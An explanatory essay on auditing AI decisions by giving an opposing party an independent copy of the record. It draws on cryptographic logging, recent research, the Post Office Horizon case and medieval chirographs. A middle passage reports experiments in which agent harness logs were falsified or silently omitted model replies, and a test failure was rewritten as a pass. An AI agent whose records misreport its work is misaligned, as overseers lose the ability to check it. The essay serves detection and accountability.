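# Independent copies held by opposing parties as a way to audit AI decisions

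## The record of an AI decision and who keeps it

Auditing an AI decision means checking afterwards what information the system received, what it produced, and whether the result followed the rules in force. This requires a record, and usually the only one is written and kept by the operator, the organisation that runs the system and uses its decisions. An old way to avoid depending on one party's record is to give a copy to someone with opposing interests, as buyers and sellers of land did with their deeds. Whether this would help with AI systems depends on what a record has to contain, who could tamper with it, and what a copy held by another party adds.

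### A disputed income figure

In an invented case, a woman applies for a benefit through an agency's web form and reports a monthly income of 1,240 pounds. The limit for her household is 1,300. The agency's AI system refuses the claim. Five months later she appeals, and the agency prints the entry from its log, which shows an income of 1,420.

Her payslips prove that she earned 1,240 but not that she typed it, and swapping two digits is an easy slip to make. A screenshot of the form would help, though the agency can reply that anyone can edit a picture. The agency can prove that its log contains 1,420 today. The refusal is consistent with that entry but doesn't confirm it. A system applying the limit correctly would have accepted 1,240 and refused 1,420, but a system loaded with the wrong limit might have refused 1,240 too, and so might one that ignored her figure and took another from an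 employer's pay report. Somebody could also have changed the entry after she complained, and the printout could look the same in all of these cases.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if two possible histories leave identical records and a claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule that uses only those records must return "undecidable".

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial at Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), in which AI picks claims for review. The DWP says staff make all the decisions, which is not how the agency in the example works. South Africa, by contrast, automated the vetting of applicants for an emergency grant. Its High Court held the system unconstitutional and the government appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide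 who gets a social grant* (2026).

Disputes over changed records also arise without AI. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found that when the DWP changed a past award of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, the claimant's online account replaced the old monthly statement with the new one. One adviser described a case in which the DWP insisted it had paid a client a carer's supplement because the payment screen showed one. The client had bank statements to compare with the screen. Another claimant's account showed 860 pounds for housing, while his adviser had a version showing 780. The DWP has since fixed this fault, and accounts now keep the earlier versions in a timeline, as Charles told an advisers' forum in *Previous versions of payment statements now viewable online*. CPAG (2024) explains to claimants how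 to save the statements as their own files.

### What the record has to contain

A decision record consists of the input, output, system version, settings and time of one AI decision. In the benefit case, it might look like this.

| Part | Entry | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reported income 1,240; any pay report the system fetched | Which figure the system worked from |
| Output | "Refuse"; any change a caseworker made before the letter went out | Whether the system or a person refused her |
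| System version | Model 4.2, income limit 1,300 | Which rules applied that day |
| Settings | The agency's instructions to the model; the score at which it refuses | Whether the agency had tuned the system to be stricter |
| Time | 3 March: form received 10:02, pay report fetched 10:03, refusal 10:04 | Which figure arrived first, and which version was running |

The input and output alone would not settle her case. Suppose the agency loaded a limit of 1,200 by mistake on 1 March and corrected it on 10 March. An auditor who has only "1,240, refused" could tell that the system malfunctioned, but not why. Rerunning the claim in August on the corrected system would produce an approval, but wouldn't show why the system refused it in March. Settings also matter, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs if its operator allows some randomness.

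Many systems also fetch documents before they answer, and those documents are part of the input even though the claimant never sent them. Universal Credit already takes earnings figures automatically from the tax authority. Mears and Howes describe a dispute over which month's pay those figures covered.

Then there are the people around the system. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that the trouble with a decision often starts outside the model, and they want records of manual data entry and of what any human in the loop did. They also insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice drifts away from written procedure. (They don't want everything recorded. Too much material buries the reader and exposes the people it describes.)

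*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record with nine fields each time a medical model is used. The record has room for last-minute edits to the model, retrieved documents and user feedback. One New York deployment produced 2.9 million records in 244 days. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that an alarm model gave lower risk scores the longer it had been since a patient's last laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not see this fault, and a log of values without times would have hidden it.

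No common format covers all of these parts. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions and finds none that captures context, logic, human overrides and timing together. A record with every field filled in can still be false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, uses "decision record" more broadly, to include the reasons for a decision and the route for challenging it, and defines four automatic checks on such records, but a false record passes all four. Brandes argues that establishing that a record is true requires something outside it, either the cited items themselves or "a second record written by a party the decider does not control".

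### Who writes, holds, reads and checks

"Who has the record?" is ambiguous, because it could mean who writes the record, who holds it, who is allowed to read it or who can check it. People arguing about audits often confuse these roles.

An AI decision's records can have several writers but only one custodian, meaning a party that holds a record and could alter, delete or withhold its own copy. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each write a log, which helps because the gateway's log can reveal an email that the agent's log omits. But the firm's own teams export all three logs to the auditor, so at the level of the organisation the firm is the only custodian. By contrast, when an agency posts a refusal letter, the agency alone writes it and the claimant holds it afterwards.

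Being allowed to read a record is weaker than holding a copy of it. DWP staff see a running history of each Universal Credit case. Claimants cannot see it in their accounts but can request the information, according to the department's guidance *Claimant history*. The online view of monthly statements covers the last six months, according to the housing charity Shelter's *check the claimants uc statements*.

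Checking a record is harder still, and there is now good evidence that reading it carefully is not enough. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the logs that an AI agent's harness (the software that runs the agent) writes about its own runs. They altered 115 logs in one place each and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The AI readers could name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so they understood the logs but had nothing to compare them with. When the researchers kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model and compared it with the logs, they caught 64 of 66 alterations in a fresh set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

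A neutral experimenter supplied their ledger, so the result supports independent records in general but is not yet evidence about records held by an opposing party. *AIREP (2026)* proposes a protocol that lets a third party check the evidence for one decision by recomputing its cryptographic links and seeing where the evidence stops.

### A counterpart copy and its lookalikes

A counterpart copy is one made at the time of the event and held by a party whose interests oppose the other holder's. In the benefit case, the claimant, who is the person the decision is about, would hold one.

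A backup protects the agency against a failed disk, but it does not protect the claimant from the agency, which can change the backup as well as the original or decline to produce it.

A right of access lets a person demand to see the agency's record later, but she can see only what the agency has kept. Mears and Howes found advisers filing access requests just to recover overwritten statements. DWP's *Customer Records Retention Schedule* (2026) sets a standard retention period for Universal Credit records of 24 months after any live interest in the case, such as an appeal, ends. The period for text messages is 90 days. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs, and *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding compliance gaps, tests against that threshold. British claimants can sometimes challenge a Universal Credit decision as late as 13 months afterwards. If an operator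 with a dispute window that long kept its logs for only six months, it would delete many of them before a challenge arrived.

An explanation states how or why a decision was made, and any errors in the record behind it carry over into the explanation. "We refused your claim because your income of 1,420 exceeds the limit" may accurately describe the system's reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute over what the claimant reported.

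### What a custodian can do to a record

The agency could alter an entry, turning 1,240 into 1,420. It could delete the entry, or just the part that shows a caseworker's edit. It could also never write the entry, which is the hardest of these to notice because it leaves nothing that looks wrong. Dai and colleagues found an unplanned example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. On 19 of 28 runs, it rejected certain replies from the model and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The agency could also invent an entry, such as a phone call in which the claimant "confirmed" the higher figure. Or it could show its records selectively, giving the tribunal the March entry without the April correction. Showing the claimant one version of a log and the tribunal another is called a split view.

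Records can be altered or lost without bad faith. The DWP's overwritten statements came from a design choice, and Mears and Howes warn that the department's internal records did not always capture the changes either, so papers prepared for a tribunal could fail to show the DWP's original decision. Deliberate tampering happens too. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who noticed that record-keeping had changed their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the content or timing of records, or falsifying them.

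The claimant is the custodian of her own copy, so she can do all of the same things to it, and she also has a motive. Any scheme that relies on her copy has to protect the agency against her.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Much of that protection comes from standard cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and does not display its contents. A toy version shows the idea: multiply each digit by its position and add up the results. For 1240 that gives 1 + 4 + 12 + 0 = 17, and for 1420 it gives 1 + 8 + 6 + 0 = 15, so the swapped digits show. Plenty of other numbers also give 17, which makes the toy useless against a cheat. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 return 64 characters, and their designers aimed to make it infeasible to find two files that share a fingerprint. If the claimant holds the hash of the March entry, the agency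 cannot later present an altered entry as the original, because the fingerprints will differ. If only the agency holds the hash, it can change the entry and compute a new one. (Chaining each entry's hash into the next makes quiet edits harder, within limits.)

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the agency's web form returns a small file reading "received 3 March, income 1,240", with the agency's signature on it. If the claimant changes the figure, the signature will fail the check. The agency cannot plausibly disown the file unless it argues that somebody stole its key. Her screenshot offered neither protection. The signature shows that the agency's key signed those words, but not that they are true.

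An ordinary timestamp is weak evidence because, as Brandes observes, whoever writes the record can write any date. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, which receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. If the claimant sends the service the hash of her screenshot on 3 March, she can show in August that the picture existed by 3 March and that she did not make it up for the appeal, though she could still have faked it before sending the hash. A trusted timestamp from March on the agency's own entry would likewise show that nobody rewrote the entry in July.

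### The proposal and its two rivals

Under the proposal, when the affected party submits information, the operator immediately returns a signed receipt stating what it received. When the system decides, the operator hands over either the rest of the decision record or a hash that commits it to the contents, which it may reveal later. The affected party, or an organisation on her side such as a union or an advice charity, keeps these where the operator cannot access them. In a dispute, each side produces its copy and a tribunal or auditor compares them. *Notarized Agents (2026)* proposes a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the receiving party attests the receipts.

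The claimant can confirm the figure she typed and the letter she received, because she saw both. She did not see the system version, the settings, the pay report or the caseworker's edit, so her copy holds only the agency's own account of those. That account is still useful because the agency gave it in March, before anyone knew there would be an appeal, and cannot replace it with a more convenient one in August.

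One alternative to independent copies is better single-custodian logging, in which only the operator or someone it controls holds the decision record. In its best form, the operator signs every entry, keeps superseded versions, sets retention periods in advance and lets outside auditors inspect the log. The DWP's timeline of past statements is a modest step in that direction, though the DWP keeps custody of the record.

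The other alternative is for a neutral third party to keep the record. When a decision is made, the operator deposits the record of it with a body that has no stake in the outcome, such as a notary, a registry or a regulator. The claimant does not have to store anything or understand a signature, and the operator cannot later edit what it deposited. But somebody has to pay this body and keep it neutral, and it can hold only what the operator sends.

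These arrangements require trust in different people. Operator logging depends on the operator, or on auditors who can detect its dishonesty. Neutral custody depends on the depositary, and on the operator having deposited everything. With counterpart copies, neither side has to trust the other's copy, but the claimant must have kept hers, and if the two copies disagree, there is no third to show which is right.

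## What a log kept by one party can and cannot prove

Most operators keep the only log of what their AI systems decide, which is reasonable because only the operator sees the whole decision. The claimant in the benefit example saw only part of it, so the agency has to record the rest, even if others keep their own records. But it is an open question whether a log that only the agency holds can settle a dispute with the agency.

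### The case for one good log

Logging an AI agent's actions takes little time. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a system that intercepts each action before it runs and writes a record that would reveal later changes. The system added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

Shaw (2026) tested a stricter design in *No Decision Without a Record*. The software, Oathpost, decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. It saves each decision to a database before it answers, and refuses to answer if it cannot save the decision. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and cut off its components in 13 ways while sending it requests. Over 70 runs, clients received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log exactly once. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and Oathpost could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single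 customer organisation. All the tests ran on one laptop. An agency that decides 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day needs about one decision every three seconds, well below that rate.

A single log also has a single format, so nobody has to reconcile different ones. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' logs with an outside ledger, they had to write separate rules for each log format and list harmless differences to ignore. On one set of records, their initial list was incomplete, and the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs as altered. A fuller list cut that to one. Comparing records kept by two parties involves the same work and some false alarms.

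A single log is easier to secure, because every extra copy of a claimant's income and household details could also be stolen. It also makes responsibility clear. If only the agency keeps the record and loses it, the agency has failed, and nobody can say that the other side should have had it. Zhao would have auditors report a lost log as a failing in its own right, even when the loss leaves the main question open.

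Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the software could only add to, but the software wrote that log itself. The other thirteen had no such log.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links the entries of a log so that changing one entry changes its hash and every later hash. The software joins each new entry to the previous hash and computes the new hash as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings.

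The toy hash used earlier (multiply each digit by its position, then add) shows the effect. Suppose the agency's log begins with three reported incomes, 1240, 1110 and 1300, and the chain starts from an agreed value of 10. The first hash covers the digits 101240 and comes to 1 + 0 + 3 + 8 + 20 + 0 = 32. The second covers 321110 and comes to 19, so the third covers 191300.

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash after the agency changes 1240 to 1420 and recomputes |
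|---|---|---|
| First claim | 32 | 30 |
| Second claim, 1110 | 19 | 15 |
| Third claim, 1300 | 34 | 26 |

If the agency changes the first entry and leaves the hashes alone, any reader who repeats the calculation will notice, because 1420 gives a hash of 30, but the log records 32. But the agency can also recompute that hash and the later ones, producing 30, 15 and 26. Every link then checks out, and a reader who has only that log cannot tell that it was altered.

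Deleting entries from the end of the log is easier still, because no hashes need recomputing. If the agency deletes the third claim, the remaining hashes, 32 and 19, are still correct. This can also happen by accident. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a 450-dollar refund just before a database crash erases the last few seconds of records. The chain is one entry shorter but still verifies, and nothing in it shows that the refund was ever recorded.

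An outside checkpoint fixes both problems. Someone beyond the operator's control holds a recent hash of the log, which commits the operator to every entry before it. If a claimants' union wrote down the hash "34" on 3 March, the agency could not later present a log ending in 26, or one that stops at 19.

### Merkle trees and checkpoints

A plain chain is awkward for a claimant because she would need every later entry, which belongs to other people, to check her own entry against the union's number.

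A Merkle tree lets the agency prove to a claimant that her claim is in the log without showing her the other claims. It combines hashes in pairs until one is left. With four claims, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each claim, then hashes A's and B's hashes together to make AB, and C's and D's to make CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which serves as the checkpoint. The agency gives the claimant who filed A the hash of B and the value CD. She hashes her own record, hashes the result together with B's hash, hashes that together with CD, and compares the answer with the root that the union holds. With a million claims, she would need about 20 values.

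Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, calls this an inclusion proof. A second kind, the consistency proof, shows that today's root extends last month's, with no earlier entry removed or changed. The draft recommends that operators regularly deposit their roots with outside systems such as timestamping services or public blockchains.

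These proofs show that no entry was removed from the log after it was added. They cannot reveal an entry that the agency never wrote, because no root ever covered it. Kamimura therefore goes too far in saying that the proofs let auditors establish that they have received all the records.

Numbering the entries has the same weakness. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on an EU forum by the maker of a logging tool, gives the example of an agent that acts three times and leaves a log holding numbers 0 and 2. The checking software reports that number 1 is missing, which works only if the logging software issued that number. If the logging software skipped the second action before numbering it, the log would hold 0 and 1 and look complete.

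In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events at a time had no checkpoint covering them yet, so a dishonest administrator could have deleted them without leaving a trace.

| What the agency does | Chain that only the agency holds | Chain or tree with a checkpoint held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry and leaves the hashes alone | Caught | Caught |
| Edits an old entry and recomputes the later hashes | Missed | Caught, if a checkpoint from before the edit covers the entry |
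| Deletes the newest entries | Missed | Caught, if a checkpoint covers them |
| Shows different logs to different readers | Missed | Caught only if the readers compare checkpoints |
| Writes a false entry at the time | Missed | Missed |
| Never writes the entry | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows are the problem for the claimant. If the agency's system changed her 1,240 to 1,420 at 10:02 on 3 March, a chain with hourly checkpoints would preserve the wrong figure.

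### Two histories with the same records

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were recorded, and it is complete if it includes every event of the relevant kind. Zhao's *Auditable Claims* proves that a party that keeps its own log cannot use the log's integrity to show that it is complete, however well it is protected.

In the model used for the proofs, the audited party (an AI agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may sign it. The party may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Other writers, such as a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through, are beyond its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one full history of the period, including all the records it leaves behind. The auditor fixes in advance a rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls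 a rule sound if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted".

Zhao's lemma about two histories with identical records has a short proof. The rule receives the same records in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable".

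A log kept by one party cannot establish a claim if the auditor would see the same evidence were the claim false. Suppose a firm truthfully says that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm in March. If the agent had also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log, and no independent record would show that email, the auditor would see the same evidence. The auditor therefore cannot support the firm's claim. Signing the log, chaining it or depositing checkpoints doesn't help, because the missing email changes none of the entries that the firm signed. Similarly, if the agent's own log is the only evidence that a person clicked "approve", the log could look the same even if nobody had clicked.

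This also hurts honest operators, such as the firm in the example, which did nothing wrong but cannot prove it from its own log.

The mathematics is short and hard to dispute, so any objection has to target the assumptions. If the audited party could invent entries as well as omit them, more possible worlds would be consistent with the log, so the impossibility results would still hold. The assumption that the other writers are accurate is weaker. In Zhao's example they all belong to the same firm, and an outsider in a dispute with that firm has no reason to assume their entries are accurate. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because a gateway that some emails could bypass would not support the claim.

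### Four emails at the gateway, three in the log

Zhao illustrates the point with the invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm hands over the agent's log for March, and the signatures and hash chain all verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a member of staff may have used the same account. The firm's authorisation server, which records what people have approved, has no matching approval. Zhao's verdict is still "undecidable", because the firm's claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and nothing yet shows who sent this one. A record of which program had connected to the gateway might settle that. The second log doesn't explain the gap in the first, but no check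 on the first log alone could have found it.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving one. Another email in the same case went to a press address. The agent's log shows that it sent the email and somebody clicked a confirmation in its chat window, and the gateway's record confirms delivery. The authorisation server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval for the email. This one email contradicts the claim that a person properly approved every message, even if half the other records are lost.

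If the agency says its log records every application correctly, one claimant can refute this with a signed receipt for 1,240 that contradicts the log, even if no other claimant kept a receipt. To support the agency's statement, an auditor would need independent records covering every application.

### A chain that verified 28 false logs

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues to show that the problem is practical. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that runs an AI coding agent, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 runs. Comparing the log with the researchers' separate ledger of the messages exposed the falsification in every run.

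The chain inevitably scored zero, because a hash computed over a false entry is a correct hash of that entry. The ledger's score is more informative, and the researchers then looked for ways to defeat the ledger. In a second experiment, they changed a failing software test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result, because it was in the messages themselves. Another part of the ledger had recorded how each process on the machine ended, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A second record can contradict the first only about things its keeper observed separately.

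An operator could also rewrite a ledger that it hosts itself. Dai and colleagues checked for this in one set of runs by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. (A provider is a supplier to the operator and not its opponent, so this shows that outside copies can exist and agree, and little about how they fare in a fight.)

### Grading evidence by who could have changed it

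Outsiders can trust some records much more than others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the evidence about an AI agent from 0 to 3 according to who could alter it without detection.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, the operator or the provider |
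| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log, with outsiders witnessing the roots | A provider that invents the record before committing to it |
| 3 | Records made inside hardware that certifies which program ran | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that its conclusion depends on. In one worked example, an AI agent checks a company's invoices, and the internal audit team uses a second agent to recheck its work from the provider's logs. Those logs are grade 1, so even with the second check, the audit could not detect it if an operator later rewrote the list of suspicious invoices.

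A record with a high grade can still mislead, because it can be intact but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who write that "Integrity is not coverage," report figures from a company that records the contents of public web pages. The company observed 3,413 addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's instrument. The company could have hashed and signed each of those partial readings, had them witnessed, and earned the top grade, and a reader would still have mistaken the first part of a page for the whole.

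Their remedy is to attach three statements to every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the recorder excluded and why. A benefits agency, for example, would state whether its log of AI refusals includes claims that timed out or that staff settled by hand. Such a statement is useful because somebody can later hold the agency to it. But because it comes from the agency, an outsider still has to trust it or test it against another record.

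### Records that disappear by accident

A log can have gaps even when its keeper acts in good faith. Shaw ran a version of Oathpost with one database setting changed, so that the database confirmed each write slightly before it was safely on disk, and killed the database once in each of five runs. The log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in every run, but all five chains still verified.

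The clients' own record of the answers they had received revealed the losses that the hash chain had missed. This is a small version of the arrangement that the counterpart-copy proposal calls for. Shaw controlled both sides, though, and so had no reason to misreport what either one held.

The faults in the main experiment also produced errors in the other direction. The log contained decisions on 287 requests whose senders never got an answer. Another 4,548 requests were answered more than two seconds later, after Oathpost's standard client software would have given up waiting. An auditor who assumed that every logged decision reached a waiting sender would be wrong about both groups.

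Shaw also collects examples from other systems. The builders of one gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in live use. Open Policy Agent, a program for enforcing rules in software, drops its oldest log entries when its memory buffer fills. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent logs with their outside ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from the SWE-agent harness, which fails to record some of the model's replies.

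An auditor who finds a gap in a log knows very little about why it is there. An operator that deliberately deleted an embarrassing record would therefore have a plausible excuse.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves the logs of high-risk AI systems with the organisations that make and use those systems. Article 12 requires the systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, which develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, which use the systems. Whether the provider or the deployer holds the log depends largely on whose computers the system runs on.

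These articles do not give the person affected by a decision a copy of the log. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer writes that explanation, presumably from its own log, so the explanation would repeat any error in the log.

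Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside checkpoints. Kamimura lists tamper-evident storage among Article 12's requirements, and *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the Act's real purpose is to require records that a stranger could verify. That may be a sensible purpose to read into the law, but its wording doesn't require such records.

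These logging duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), confirms that the amendment is in force and that the high-risk deadlines have moved. According to Zhao, the logging requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it applies from 2 August 2028. Older accounts, including Kamimura's, still give 2 August 2026.

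### The Post Office and Horizon

The main British example of people losing to an institution's own computer records involved Horizon, non-AI accounting software that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, most of them self-employed, ran the branches under contract. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and in many cases prosecuted, usually bringing the case itself.

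Fujitsu held the full archive of branch transactions, and the Post Office could order extracts up to an annual quota. Sub-postmasters had only the reports their own terminals could produce, which covered a limited period and often gave no clue to where a shortfall had come from. They also could not see Fujitsu's internal list of known errors.

Until 2000, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that rule just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that, as a result, people were wrongly accused of fraud and false accounting, many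 were convicted and jailed, and others were driven into bankruptcy and homelessness.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Two years later, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's data, and no independent evidence showed that any money had gone missing.

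Better protection of the archive would not have saved the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu's witness statements for prosecutions described checksum seals on the archived files, which work much as hashes do. A seal shows that a file has not changed since it entered the archive, but by then a bug could already have created a shortfall. A transaction that Fujitsu inserted remotely would have entered a hash chain like any other. A duplicate of Horizon's data at each branch would have contained the same errors, although a sub-postmaster could at least have checked it line by line for transactions she didn't recognise. A separate record of what customers had paid in and taken out would have been more useful, because it could have differed from Horizon's.

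A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) tracks the government's response to its recommendations. The inquiry found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was accurate the whole time that version was in use.

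## Duplicate deeds, notaries, registries and sealed samples

The sub-postmasters had little evidence to dispute Horizon's figures because the other side held the full record. Medieval landowners faced a similar risk with deeds, since whoever kept the parchment could scrape out a line and write another. To prevent this, they wrote the agreement twice and each party kept a copy. Later arrangements added a copy for a court, or left the only original with an official whom both sides had to trust. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries, so their failures are well known.

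### One sheet, cut through a word

To make a chirograph, a scribe wrote the same agreement twice on one sheet of parchment. He wrote a word, usually *cirographum*, in large letters between the two texts, then cut the sheet in two through the word, often along a wavy line. Each party took a piece. Medieval Writing's *Chirographs, Indentures and Final Concords* explains that the parties checked the pieces later by fitting them back together. If the edges and the severed letters matched, both pieces had come from the same sheet.

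That check can catch a forged deed, but it misses changes to the text of a genuine one. Suppose a man buys fourteen acres and forges a new deed for forty. He can trace the edge of his genuine half, but the ink strokes must also line up with those on the seller's half, which he doesn't have. If he instead scrapes "fourteen" off his genuine half and writes "forty", the edges still match, and the change shows only when someone compares the two texts. Even then, a reader can't tell from the figures whether the buyer raised his or the seller lowered hers.

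Seals and lists of witnesses helped with this, at least while the witnesses lived. But there was usually no central copy, so once one half of a chirograph was lost, nobody could check the other. Historians rarely find both halves.

The split tally applied the same idea to sums of money. A clerk cut notches across a stick and split it lengthwise through them. At the English Exchequer, a cut as wide as a palm stood for a thousand pounds and one as wide as a barleycorn for a single pound, according to Skambraks's *Tally sticks as media of knowledge*. Adler's *Jewish Tallies of the Thirteenth Century* explains that the payer took the longer piece, called the stock. The other side kept the shorter piece, called the foil. Putting the two together exposed any tampering with the notches, according to the University of London's *Tally sticks*. Wood has an advantage over parchment because a cheat can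 add a notch but can't easily fill one in. If the pieces disagree, the one with the extra notch is more likely to be the fake.

A tally stick could prove only the quantity its notches recorded. Skambraks describes a case from 1469 in which a German baker sued a miller for unpaid bread and relied on a stick with one notch for each loaf. The miller replied that he had already worked off the debt, which the stick could neither confirm nor refute.

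### The foot of the fine

English courts solved the problem of two copies that disagree by keeping a third. When the parties to a land dispute settled, they recorded the agreement in a "final concord", or fine. Under Henry II, they each got half of a chirograph. From 1195, the scribe wrote the text three times on one sheet, twice side by side and once across the bottom (Phillips, 2012, *A Short Introduction to Feet of Fines*). Once the sheet was cut, the person gaining the land and the person giving it up took the upper pieces, and the royal treasury kept the bottom one, called the foot. Medieval Writing's *Chirographs, Indentures and Final Concords (2)* shows a rare complete set from 1272, with the wavy cuts still visible through the decorated letters.

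If the buyer's piece now said forty acres and the seller's fourteen, the foot would show which of them had changed.

By the late Middle Ages, nearly all fines came from pretended lawsuits between parties who had already agreed on a transfer of land and wanted the court to record it. Phillips counts at least 400 fines a year for most of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The two main fees typically came to two-thirds of a pound, although the second varied a great deal. The number of fines and the fees people paid suggest demand for a record in official hands, but people were also paying for a fine's legal effects. It had the force of law, and for long periods it set a deadline after which outsiders could no longer claim the land.

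The treasury's copies could be lost or damaged too. No Nottinghamshire fines survive from between 1445 and 1461, and one file holds a packet of scraps labelled as the remains of Lincoln fines "eaten by rats". Officials could also tamper with records. An old legal manual at the Maryland State Archives describes a statute of Henry VI that made it a felony to embezzle or erase court records. Half the jury investigating such a case had to be officers and attorneys of the courts, presumably because they knew how the records worked. A later statute, which Linguistic DNA reproduces in abridged form, put a judge in charge of enrolling fines and required him to examine and sign the roll or face a five-pound penalty.

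None of this helped when all three pieces were false from the start. An early law book, also in the Linguistic DNA collection, discusses what happens if an impostor goes to court in a landowner's name and makes a fine of his land. The three pieces would fit together and agree on every word, and the owner could only sue for deceit. Some false entries involved no fraud. By Tudor times, Phillips notes, the price in a fine was a notional figure, twenty times the yearly value given on the writ. All three copies would therefore have agreed on a price that the buyer had not actually paid.

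When a married woman gave up land, the judges questioned her separately to see whether her husband had forced her to agree, something no copy could show.

### A chest with three locks

Records of loans went through a similar change, and the surviving documents show which safeguard people came to rely on.

In 1190 a mob in York attacked the city's Jews, many of whom died, and burned the records of money owed to Jewish lenders. Four years later the Crown ordered a new system for such loans, and *Judicial Records of 1194* translates the order. The parties had to make each loan before two Christians, two Jews, two scribes and a royal clerk, and record it in a two-part chirograph. The lender kept the part with the borrower's seal. The other part went into a common chest with three locks. The Christians held one key, the Jews another and the clerk the third, so no group could open the chest alone.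 Each group also kept its own roll of repayments.

The chest protected lenders against another fire. It gave less protection to the borrower, who held neither part of the chirograph. In 1233 the Crown added a third part, so lender, borrower and chest each had one. In 1239 the Crown ordered borrowers to seal the chest's part as well as the lender's.

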